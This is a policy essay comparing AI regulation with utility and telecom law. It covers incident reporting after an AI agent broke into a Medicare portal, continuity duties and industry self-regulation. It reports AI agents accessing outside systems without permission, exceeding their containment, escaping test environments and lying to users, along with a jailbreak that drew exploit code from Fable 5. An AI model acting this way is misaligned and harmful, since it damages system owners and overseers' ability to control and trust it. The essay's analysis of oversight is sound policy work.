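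Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) identifies three recommendations that bear directly on incident reporting. Recommendation 3 is for the government to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of events including misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of encouraging timely reports, including of near misses, for example by legally protecting those who report. Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

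Other recommendations deal with the government's own weaknesses. EconoTimes lists AI training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer government systems exposed to the public internet. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans are to examine how AI could change the hazards in those plans and report by the end of 2026.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further than the cautious wording of recommendation 3. He told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, and the government said companies would have to report immediately when a model went rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The exact deadline meant by "immediately" and the definition of an incident remain unsettled, as Piper Alderman notes.

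A parliamentary committee on AI has since made 46 recommendations of its own, including clear reporting deadlines. It also wants evaluators inside each developer with access similar to an employee's, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). An evaluator inside OpenAI who could see its security records might have learned of the Medicare incident in August.

A law would still need someone competent to receive the reports, and its deadline would do little unless someone enforced it. Albanese has promised that new national standards will set out a proper way to notify the government, which should end the use of public inboxes. But Services Australia also has a poor record with its own legal reporting duties. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25 it sent the privacy regulator 165 notices of data breaches, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach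 exposure*. It sent 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of the incident, compared with OpenAI's 29 days.

### What could replace user-minutes?

The FCC can measure telephone outages in user-minutes because an outage is usually worse when it lasts longer and affects more people. This measure does not work for AI agents. The Medicare break-in involved one agent and took about an hour, and the portal kept running throughout. No user-minutes were lost until Services Australia shut the portal down almost three months later, so the measure would have counted only the shutdown. User-minutes could still be useful for measuring interruptions to an AI service.

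Counting the outside systems an agent enters would be somewhat better. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers in July and entered one Medicare server in June, and the July breach was clearly more serious. But an agent that enters the single computer controlling a dam could do far more damage than one that enters 41 servers holding public data.

Telecom carriers must also report some failures, such as the loss of a mobile switching center, no matter how many customers they affect. AI rules could likewise list events that developers must always report.

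Unauthorized access to someone else's system is probably the best event to make reportable first. The owner's logs can often confirm it, and the developer can report it without knowing how much harm resulted. A developer sees only its own side of the incident. OpenAI could say that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but Services Australia had to search its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything else. If reports were required only after proof of serious harm, OpenAI might never have had to report the incident.

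A reporting rule should define "unauthorized" in a way that distinguishes between an agent that downloads a public table, one that asks for a private file and accepts a refusal, and one that breaks in. The Australian government said agents had also interacted with three other public websites, including one that publishes crime statistics. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those interactions appeared entirely normal and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the later account of the emails describes a failed attempt to obtain non-public data from one of the three sites.

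Requiring developers to report loss of containment, where an agent gets outside the limits its developer set for a task, would often give an earlier warning. This threshold would have covered the messages OpenAI's agents left for one another in May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach. But it could miss the Medicare incident, because the agent was doing internet research and OpenAI had presumably let it go online. It would cover that incident only if the written limits forbade the agent from bypassing another organization's access controls.

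A failed shutdown, in which a model keeps operating after staff have tried to stop it, should have a very short reporting deadline because the danger may still be growing. This rule would rarely apply, and only after someone has noticed a problem. During the break-in, nobody tried to stop the Medicare agent because nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening.

Each of these events covers cases the others miss, so a regulator could use all of them, with different deadlines. The scheme below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

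| Event | First notice | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A model continues after a shutdown attempt, or someone or something copies its weights to an outside system | 2 hours | Regulator |
| An agent enters an outside system without permission | 24 hours | Regulator and the system's owner |
| An agent breaks its written limits but stays inside the developer's systems | 72 hours | Regulator |
| A safeguard blocks an agent's attempt to do any of these things | Totals every three months | Regulator |

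Under this scheme, OpenAI would have warned Services Australia by August 13, four weeks earlier than it did. The first notice could be a few lines long, and the developer could withdraw it if the alarm proved false, as telephone carriers can. The notice would have to be due as soon as staff had good reason to suspect an incident. A rule that required notice only after a full investigation would have allowed OpenAI to spend weeks "validating" the facts.

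The scheme would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI found the break-in. Shortening that delay requires a separate duty to monitor agents while they work or to search their records at fixed intervals. Without such a duty, a reporting rule favours developers that don't look for incidents.

### Near misses and floods of reports

A regulator can learn from near misses before anyone is hurt. Under the grid's tree standard, for example, a branch inside the clearance distance is a violation even if the power stays on. The closest equivalent in California's AI law is its deception clause. It applies before any physical harm, but it covers only one kind of behaviour and requires the developer to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

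If developers report every near miss, a small office could easily overlook an important one. OpenAI's review of past activity covered "billions" of agent runs. If a company carried out one billion runs in a year and a safeguard stopped something suspicious in one of every million, it would have 1,000 near misses to report, or about 19 a week. The FCC had a milder version of this problem when its outdated circuit threshold produced more and more reports of minor faults.

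Quarterly totals would reduce the load. Developers could sort them by the safeguard involved and describe a few of the worst cases in full. The regulator would also need to know how many runs each developer had carried out. A developer that reports 1,000 blocked attempts in a billion runs has one fiftieth the rate of one that reports 50 in a million. The lower rate may mean that the developer is safer, or only that its monitor is weaker.

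### Protection for those who report

A developer will be reluctant to describe a near miss in detail if the regulator can use that description as grounds for a fine. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a reporting program run by NASA, which does not regulate pilots. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

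Australia has "limited use" protections, which restrict how regulators can use certain information about cyber incidents that a company discloses voluntarily. The parliamentary committee wants to extend them to AI incident reports that companies must file by law. A regulator could not base a penalty on the report, but it could investigate independently and penalize the company based on other evidence. This seems a reasonable compromise, although investigators will often learn from the report where to look.

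The possible criminal offence would give executives a reason to keep internal reviews narrow, because they could go to prison over what a review finds. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues for criminal liability because the companies are too wealthy for fines to matter, and he may well be right about fines of $1 million. The proposed offence would apply only if a company failed to take reasonable steps. One way to weaken the incentive for narrow reviews would be to count an honest search and a prompt report among those steps, which would make concealment riskier than reporting.

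The Medicare case is unlikely to lead to a penalty. Australian police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Employees who report problems need protection too, because their company may decide not to report them. California bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

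These protections cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the Medicare logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A safety specialist who thought the break-in was serious but not potentially catastrophic would probably have to rely on it too.

### Sharing reports between governments

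As more states pass laws, a developer may have to report the same incident to several offices under different deadlines, while each office sees only some of the incidents. California and New York have both tried to limit the duplication. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and Davis Polk, a law firm, describes a similar power for New York's new office. But the federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might not learn about incidents at companies based there unless federal officials pass the reports on.

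California's attorney general and emergency office may send reports to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The law does not specify whether this includes agencies in other states or mention foreign governments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York use a platform that financial regulators already have for exchanging confidential information. This would be much quicker than waiting for Congress, and convenient because New York's AI office is inside a financial regulator.

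Wider sharing increases the chance of a leak, and a detailed incident report may describe a flaw that the system's owner has not yet fixed. Recipients could get the technical details in stages, starting with the owner of the affected system and the government's cybersecurity specialists. Other states would at first need only the type of incident, the developer's name and the safeguard that failed, which is enough to ask whether the same thing could happen again.

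## Could AI developers be given a duty to keep their services running?

Incident reports mostly cover models doing something they should not, but customers can also suffer when a model they rely on stops working. Utility law has several duties that address loss of service, though none guarantees uninterrupted service.

### What utilities owe their customers

A utility's duty to serve requires it to accept every customer in its territory and limits when it can stop serving them. It can disconnect a customer for a lawful reason such as an unpaid bill, usually after a warning, but it cannot drop a street just because the street has become unprofitable. The duty concerns access more than reliability, and utilities' terms of service commonly limit what they owe customers after an outage.

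Section 214 of the Communications Act forbids a telephone company to discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community until the FCC certifies that this will not harm "public convenience and necessity". Under the FCC's traditional procedure, the carrier notifies its customers, applies, and may stop service after 31 days (60 for a dominant carrier) unless the FCC intervenes. The FCC mainly considers whether customers can find an adequate substitute and what it would cost them. It can also authorize an emergency stop without the usual steps. But the requirement does not cover mobile carriers, which the FCC exempted in 1994, or internet access, so it no longer protects the services most Americans use every day.

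The federal Telecommunications Service Priority program sets the order of repairs. Hospitals, 911 centers, power companies and similar organizations can enroll their most important circuits. The government gives each circuit a level from 1 to 5, and carriers must restore them in that order, before any circuits that aren't enrolled. The program sets no deadline for repairs.

Electricity planners also try to keep enough generation in reserve. A common target is one day of shortage in ten years. To meet it, planners simulate many possible years with different weather, demand and breakdowns, and add capacity until supply falls short on an average of 0.1 days a year. A day counts even if the shortage lasts only 20 minutes. The target excludes outages caused by broken local wires. States and regional grid operators set it because Section 215 does not let NERC set adequacy standards.

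An AI developer could adopt some of these duties at little cost, such as giving notice before withdrawing a model. Keeping a priority list also costs little until service fails, but spare capacity costs money every day.

### How often AI services fail

Availability is the share of time that a service works. A service with 99.9 percent availability is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and one with 99.99 percent for about 53 minutes.

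The large developers publish their own uptime figures. Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82 percent for claude.ai, its chatbot's website, over the 90 days to June 10, 2026, and 99.36 percent over the 90 days to August 26. OpenAI reported 99.91 percent for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026. The table converts these rates into hours a year and does the same for the companies' APIs, which let other firms' software use the models.

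| Service | Period | Availability | Outage at that rate over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | 103 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 56 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | 47 hours |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 7.9 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 53 minutes |

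OpenAI is well ahead, but the periods differ and each company decides what to count. OpenAI combines all customer tiers, models and types of error, and warns that individual customers may fare differently. On February 3, 2026, some people had trouble loading or starting ChatGPT conversations, and full recovery took more than two hours, according to OpenAI's *Some users may experience issues loading or starting conversations* (2026). A fault like that can have very little effect on an average across 12 components.

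Single failures usually last minutes or hours. OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT, Sora, and API* (2025) records a full outage in February 2025 that ended within about ten minutes. In April 2026, Claude was unavailable or unreliable for 78 minutes, and Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) lists the version for government customers among the affected products. On November 25, 2026, ChatGPT and its workplace and coding tools returned more errors than usual for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) by IsAIDownNow, an independent tracker.

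The number of failures may bother business customers more than their length. Anthropic logged at least one incident on each of nine consecutive days in August, although some affected only one model or an add-on.

### How far customers depend on AI, and whether they can switch

The reported effects of these outages are mild compared with those of power and telephone failures. People lost access to chatbots and coding assistants, whereas AT&T's 2024 outage blocked calls to 911 and people died in the Texas power cuts. This evidence does not yet justify giving developers of general-purpose AI the same duties as utilities.

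But the way people depend on AI services is changing as customers leave scheduled work to them. Anthropic (2026) recorded that during an outage on November 13, some of the tasks customers had scheduled for Claude ran more than two hours late and others did not run. A company that has left a nightly job to an agent may not discover a failure until someone needs the result, whereas a person using a chatbot notices at once and can do something else.

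Someone who only wants a question answered can open a rival chatbot in a minute. To switch, a company that has built a model into its software must adapt its instructions to the new model, retest the results and perhaps sign another contract. It can do this work in advance and keep a second provider ready. If two services are each down 0.5 percent of the time and fail independently, a customer who can use either will have no service for about 13 minutes a year, compared with 44 hours for a customer who has only one.

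AI services do not always fail independently. On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. OpenAI's began at 10:43 a.m. Eastern time, after the other two, and all three companies had restored service by 1:07 p.m., according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Grok's outage lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes. Reports about ChatGPT on the tracking site Downdetector rose from more than 5,000 to over 74,000 during the morning, according to dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026). Microsoft's Azure cloud was also having trouble, which led to speculation about a common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error, but the companies' explanations did not settle whether the outages shared a cause. Users switching all at once could also overload the services that still work, much as returning phones overloaded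 AT&T's registration systems.

Faults also spread from one supplier to another. In November, Claude's tools for searching Microsoft email and calendars failed for more than 24 hours because of a fault at Microsoft. Switching to a second AI provider would not have helped a customer that kept all its email with Microsoft.

### Rules for suppliers to banks

Financial regulators already have rules for this kind of dependence, and the rules can cover suppliers that are not utilities. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, places most of its duties on banks, insurers and other financial firms. They must report major technology incidents, test their resilience and include certain terms in suppliers' contracts. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists terms on business continuity, notice of incidents, return of data, termination and access for auditors.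 An AI developer that wants a bank as a customer therefore has to accept duties that no law imposes on it directly. In July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors explained how firms should manage the risks of frontier models, but they added no legal duties for developers.

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents under DORA in 2025, and suppliers caused about 29 percent of them, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. If AI model failures begin to appear among the serious incidents, regulators will have much better evidence that firms depend on a developer than its number of users provides.

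DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical. The criteria include the supplier's systemic importance, its role in essential financial activities and whether alternatives are available, as Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) explains. The authorities start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

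An overseer can then demand information from the supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier for refusing to cooperate, but not for rejecting a recommendation. If the supplier rejects one, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. This is an odd sanction for a continuity rule because it cuts off the service the rule is meant to protect, but it gives the supplier a strong reason to follow recommendations.

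The authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. By December 2, 2026, they had not added any specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* quotes Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank, who expected such a developer to join the list "sooner rather than later". Marc Andries, joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably qualify, but gave no timetable. One possible reason for their interest is that official oversight might reassure cautious banks.

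Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury may designate a supplier only if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but no specialist AI developer. In January, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

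The British rules cover only the suppliers' services to finance. They require each supplier to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for those services and to plan for their termination. Such a limit would suit AI better than a fixed availability target, because losing a model that screens payments for fraud might cause harm within minutes, while a model that summarizes research could be down for a week without much harm.

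Both lists already cover AI indirectly. Google sells its own models through its cloud, and banks can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's. But a cloud company cannot keep a model available after the developer withdraws it. It is also unclear how much control European regulators have over American parent companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports this doubt about the cloud providers. An order from the US government could interrupt a European bank's service whatever the bank's regulator wanted.

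### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government issued such an order in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12, an export control directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

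The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some of its competitors', and says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could do the same. The company had an obvious commercial interest in that finding.

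Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after about 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

If a law had required each model to be available 99.9 percent of the time, the suspension would have used up about 49 years of permitted downtime. Yet claude.ai's reported availability was still 99.36 percent over the 90 days to August 26, a period that includes the whole suspension, because the website and other models still worked. A continuity rule would therefore have to specify whether it protects access to the developer's service or to a particular model.

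The order probably did less harm because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few businesses could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have done far more damage. Stopping a model before release avoids the conflict almost entirely. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). That frustrated people waiting for the model but took nothing away from existing users.

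### Ways to protect customers during a safety stop

Most proposals for an AI regulator pay little attention to the customers of a model the regulator stops. Thomas, for example, would let the supervisor suspend a released model after a major violation but includes no duty to keep a substitute running. If a model that a hospital relies on to sort referrals has to be stopped overnight, the developer needs to be free to act immediately, but the hospital will need a substitute by morning.

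An earlier model is the obvious fallback. Anthropic's older models kept working in June, and requests to Fable 5 that the new filter blocks now go to Opus 4.8. The hospital could move to an older model the same day if it had already tested one. A rule could require developers to name a fallback for each new model and keep it available for a fixed period.

Moving users to an older model protects them much better against the withdrawal of a newer one than against technical faults. Faults can affect several models at once, as on August 24, when errors rose on Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 for nearly three hours. The older model may also share the flaw that forced the withdrawal. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, moving users to them removed little of the risk that worried the government.

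Routine retirements are easier to regulate because there is no emergency. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. A duty to give 90 days' notice, with an exception for safety, would have spared users the surprise. Requiring full approval, as Section 214 does, seems excessive. A regulator would have to decide whether the new model was an adequate substitute for each kind of user, and the developer would have to keep computers running the old one in the meantime.

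Controlled load shedding is the best pattern for cases where the danger comes from only part of what a model can do. Utilities choose in advance which circuits they will cut and which, such as those serving hospitals, they will try to spare. A developer could prepare stages in the same way. For a suspected weakness in a model's cybersecurity safeguards, they might be:

1. Send all cybersecurity requests to an older model.
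2. Turn off the tools that let the model run code or reach the internet.
3. Limit the model to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has verified.
4. Disable the model for everyone.

The hospital would keep its service through the first three stages if the developer had verified it and sorting referrals did not need those tools. In June, Anthropic went straight to the fourth stage because it could not apply the third by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such checks. Anthropic built something close to the first stage while the model was offline. The interruption might have been much narrower if both the checks and this first-stage measure had been ready on June 12 and the government had accepted partial measures.

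A utility knows how much load it has shed, but a developer that blocks one function cannot be sure that users won't get the same help by rewording their requests. If the safeguards have failed across many kinds of dangerous request, or the model is evading its operators' control, the developer should skip to the fourth stage.

Lists of protected customers also tend to grow. In February 2021, Texas utilities had to cut so much power, and protect so many circuits, that they could not rotate the outages among the remaining circuits, so some households went without power for days. Every customer that considered its work essential would press AI developers for similar protection. But developers can already offer some customers better service. Claude for Government had 100 percent availability in the 90 days to August 26, well above the figure for the public website.

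Any continuity law would also need an exemption for safety stops, protecting developers from fines and from customers' claims for lost service when they stop a model in good faith or on a government order. A company could abuse this exemption by calling an embarrassing crash a safety stop, so the law could require the developer to record its reasons at the time and send them to the regulator within 72 hours. The regulator would then judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, even if the danger later proved small. The developer would still have to warn its customers, return their data and offer the fallback where that was safe.

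### The case against any duty

Utilities accepted the duty to serve along with protected territories and guaranteed rates, and AI developers have neither. If a developer runs its service from three equal sites and must be able to lose any one of them at the busiest hour, it can sell only two thirds of its capacity at that hour. It could recover some of the cost by using the remaining third for training runs that can pause at short notice. A small company with one site would have to pay for another before it could compete.

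A duty could also make customers less careful. A bank that expects the law to keep its model running has less reason to test a second provider, and the longer it waits, the harder it is to switch. The EU and UK regimes reduce this risk by keeping financial firms responsible for their suppliers, including those that regulators oversee directly. A bank can also judge better than a developer how long it can do without a model.

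The greatest danger is that fines for downtime would keep a harmful model running, even with an exemption for safety stops. If evidence of a serious flaw emerged on a Friday evening, lawyers would ask whether it qualified for the exemption, and the model might stay online until Monday while engineers collected more. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a cybersecurity evaluation continue after a warning about its agents, even though the test served no customers. A duty to prepare a fallback would make it easier to shut a model down, because people who know that a hospital can switch to an older model have less reason to hesitate.

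## Would rules written with the industry's help be strict enough?

Most proposals for an American AI regulator would let developers help write the rules they must follow, including any rule on when to stop a model. Developers have much of the knowledge needed to write these rules, but strict rules would also burden them. Utilities have been in this position since the 1960s. After the blackout of 1965, Congress considered a bill to give the Federal Power Commission more authority over grid reliability. The utilities opposed it and offered to set up their own council, which became NERC, as Macey and colleagues recount.

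### When self-regulation works

According to Macey and colleagues, self-regulation depends on expertise, firms' willingness to police one another, and either a match between the industry's goals and the public's or a supervisor that can correct the result. Firms are most likely to police one another in an industry that is "small, relatively homogeneous, and interconnected". A few similar firms can easily notice when one of them cuts corners, and each may suffer for it. In a large and varied industry, a firm can more easily ignore the common rules, and a dominant group can write rules that mainly burden its competitors.

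Expertise is still the best argument for NERC's role on the grid. FERC has trouble hiring engineers because the industry pays more. But NERC's members know conventional power plants best. Solar, wind and battery plants connect through inverters, electronic devices that respond to disturbances differently from spinning turbines. NERC's frequency rules did not account for this difference. In November 2022 FERC told NERC to plan how to register more of these plants, and proposed requiring new standards for them.

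The knowledge gap is probably wider in AI. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. These people increasingly work for private companies.

There are few frontier developers, which should make it easier to notice when one of them cheats. But they don't agree that they need common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The three companies could go ahead without Meta, but each strict rule would then give them a reason to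 envy a competitor that didn't have to follow it.

They also have no government backstop. The White House told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Grid reliability rules also started within the industry, which left them without legal force for almost forty years.

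### Who pays for a stricter rule

A regulated utility can profit from a strict rule. If it spends $100 million on sturdier equipment and its state regulator allows a 10 percent return, it earns about $10 million in the first year, and its customers also repay the $100 million over time. It may volunteer to do more than the rule requires. In 2019 FERC approved a request from Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, to follow cybersecurity standards that Duke described as stricter than NERC's.

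Competition removed this incentive in much of the country. A federal task force concluded in 1998 that voluntary cooperation had worked while utilities could recover their reliability costs through their rates. It called the voluntary system "clearly unsustainable" where utilities could no longer do this.

A safety rule may hurt a frontier developer most by delaying its releases. In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to near-weekly model releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Suppose a new model would bring in $300 million a month and its developer holds it back for 30 days of extra testing. The developer loses about $300 million, and some customers may sign long contracts with a rival. If every developer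 has to wait 30 days, each still loses revenue, but none can use a rival's delay to take its customers.

A developer may therefore want a common rule that it would not follow alone, much as utilities asked Congress for binding standards in the 1990s. But it has less reason to want a strict rule, because each extra week of testing costs every member money, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not customers, such as patients at a hospital that hackers might otherwise attack.

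Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, notes that the industry-funded regulator Google proposes would have to balance safety with "speed to market in a global race". He argues that a regulator should be able to delay a system's release while the evidence is incomplete. But if speed is also a national priority, a company can portray such caution as a threat to the country, and its release schedule can "quietly become part of the national interest".

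Developers do sometimes hold back a model at their own expense when no rule requires it. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its newest model, after internal tests showed it was adept at lying to users. Zuckerberg argues that developers have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, and this case partly supports him. But a developer has less commercial reason to hold back a model that breaks into a stranger's server, because that may not drive away paying customers the way lying to them does.

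### Does one developer's accident hurt the others?

The usual reply is that developers will police one another because a disaster at one company would bring restrictions on all of them. The best-known example of this kind of self-policing is the nuclear power industry, the subject of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, watch the operators at work and grade the plant. The utilities' chief executives hear the grades together, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO does not publish its reports, so plant managers can speak more freely to the inspectors.

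Safety improved considerably after INPO began work. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO was not the only cause of the improvement.

Peer pressure had limits even in this industry. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO and the NRC also failed to prevent a near miss at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant owned by FirstEnergy, the company whose untrimmed trees set off the 2003 blackout. In 2002, workers at the plant discovered that acid had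 eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid to a thin inner lining. The NRC had let FirstEnergy postpone an inspection that might have found the damage sooner.

INPO also began with advantages that AI developers lack. Its founding members were mostly regulated utilities that could recover their safety costs from customers. They served separate territories and were not racing to release a product. Since 1975, federal law has also given reactor operators a financial stake in one another's safety. If an accident at one reactor causes enough damage, the operators of all the others have to help pay for it, and their share can now exceed $100 million per reactor. Nothing comparable requires Google to pay for harm caused by an OpenAI model.

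The events of September 2026 give the shared-fate argument some support. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that models had escaped their test environments. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster work on independent oversight of AI companies in general and on a "kill switch" for rogue models. Australia's planned law would also cover every frontier developer that operates there. The US federal response was much softer. President Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax", and the White House accord that month was voluntary. A developer that expects a response like this has little reason to spend money policing its rivals. A fatal accident might change that quickly, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators even though it killed no one, but the stricter rules would come too late for the victims.

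OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating something close to peer review. Under a legally binding agreement, each would let the other probe its commercially available models for weaknesses, and neither would keep the other's data. The plan would be a useful start, but it leaves out internal models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95 percent of the agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach were running an internal research model. A rival with access only to commercial models could not have examined that model, whereas an INPO team can watch a control room at work.

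Independent evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, would come closer to INPO's inspections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September, and his company committed to it. But when access is voluntary, the developer can end it. Fladgate reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although it and most other leading developers had been submitting models for two years.

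### Votes and independent directors

NERC's main protection against capture (a regulator serving the companies it regulates) is that no company has many votes. But a company can vote in every segment it qualifies for, which weakens this protection. A large utility can vote as a transmission owner, a generator and a supplier to customers, and it may also influence the regional bodies that vote. Macey and colleagues find that major utilities have voting power in up to five of the ten segments.

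In 2023, the ballot register listed 125 transmission owners, 117 generators and 105 suppliers. A utility with one vote in each of those groups would have less than half of 1 percent of the total weighted vote, so it would need many allies to block a standard.

With five large developers, each would have 20 percent of the votes. If a rule needed two thirds, four developers would have to support it, so any two could block it. Under a simple majority, three could pass a rule that mainly burdened the other two.

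Giving other groups a vote helps only a little. Suppose developers, business customers and independent researchers each have a third of the vote, and a rule needs two thirds to pass. A rule that all the developers oppose then passes only if every customer and researcher supports it. If one of ten customers sides with the developers, support falls to 63 percent and the rule fails. Developers could probably find such an ally, since their largest customers include cloud companies that have invested in them.

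On a board of seven independent directors and five from industry, the independents can outvote the industry only if all seven agree, so the choice of each one matters a great deal. NERC's trustees have no current ties to the companies it regulates, but a committee of industry sectors elects them, and many used to work for utilities. Macey and colleagues suggest reserving perhaps a third of the seats for additional public representatives chosen by the public or the government.

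Even a board with a public majority can come to resemble the industry. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry, but critics say many of the public governors have strong connections to finance. The Council on Foreign Relations paper describes a related worry about "composition drift", in which changes in the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities.

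An AI body would have to choose its independents from a very small group. Stocktwits lists Paul Christiano among the possible scientific advisers to the planned industry body. He already advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. His expertise would be valuable to all three, but if the industry body had to judge an OpenAI model and CAISI then had to review its work, he might have ties to every side.

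Industry funding creates another conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations authors compare a regulator funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose securities they rated. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This is stricter than NERC's arrangement, in which compulsory charges also pay for drafting the rules. At NERC, though, the companies' control of the drafting is probably a greater danger than the funding.

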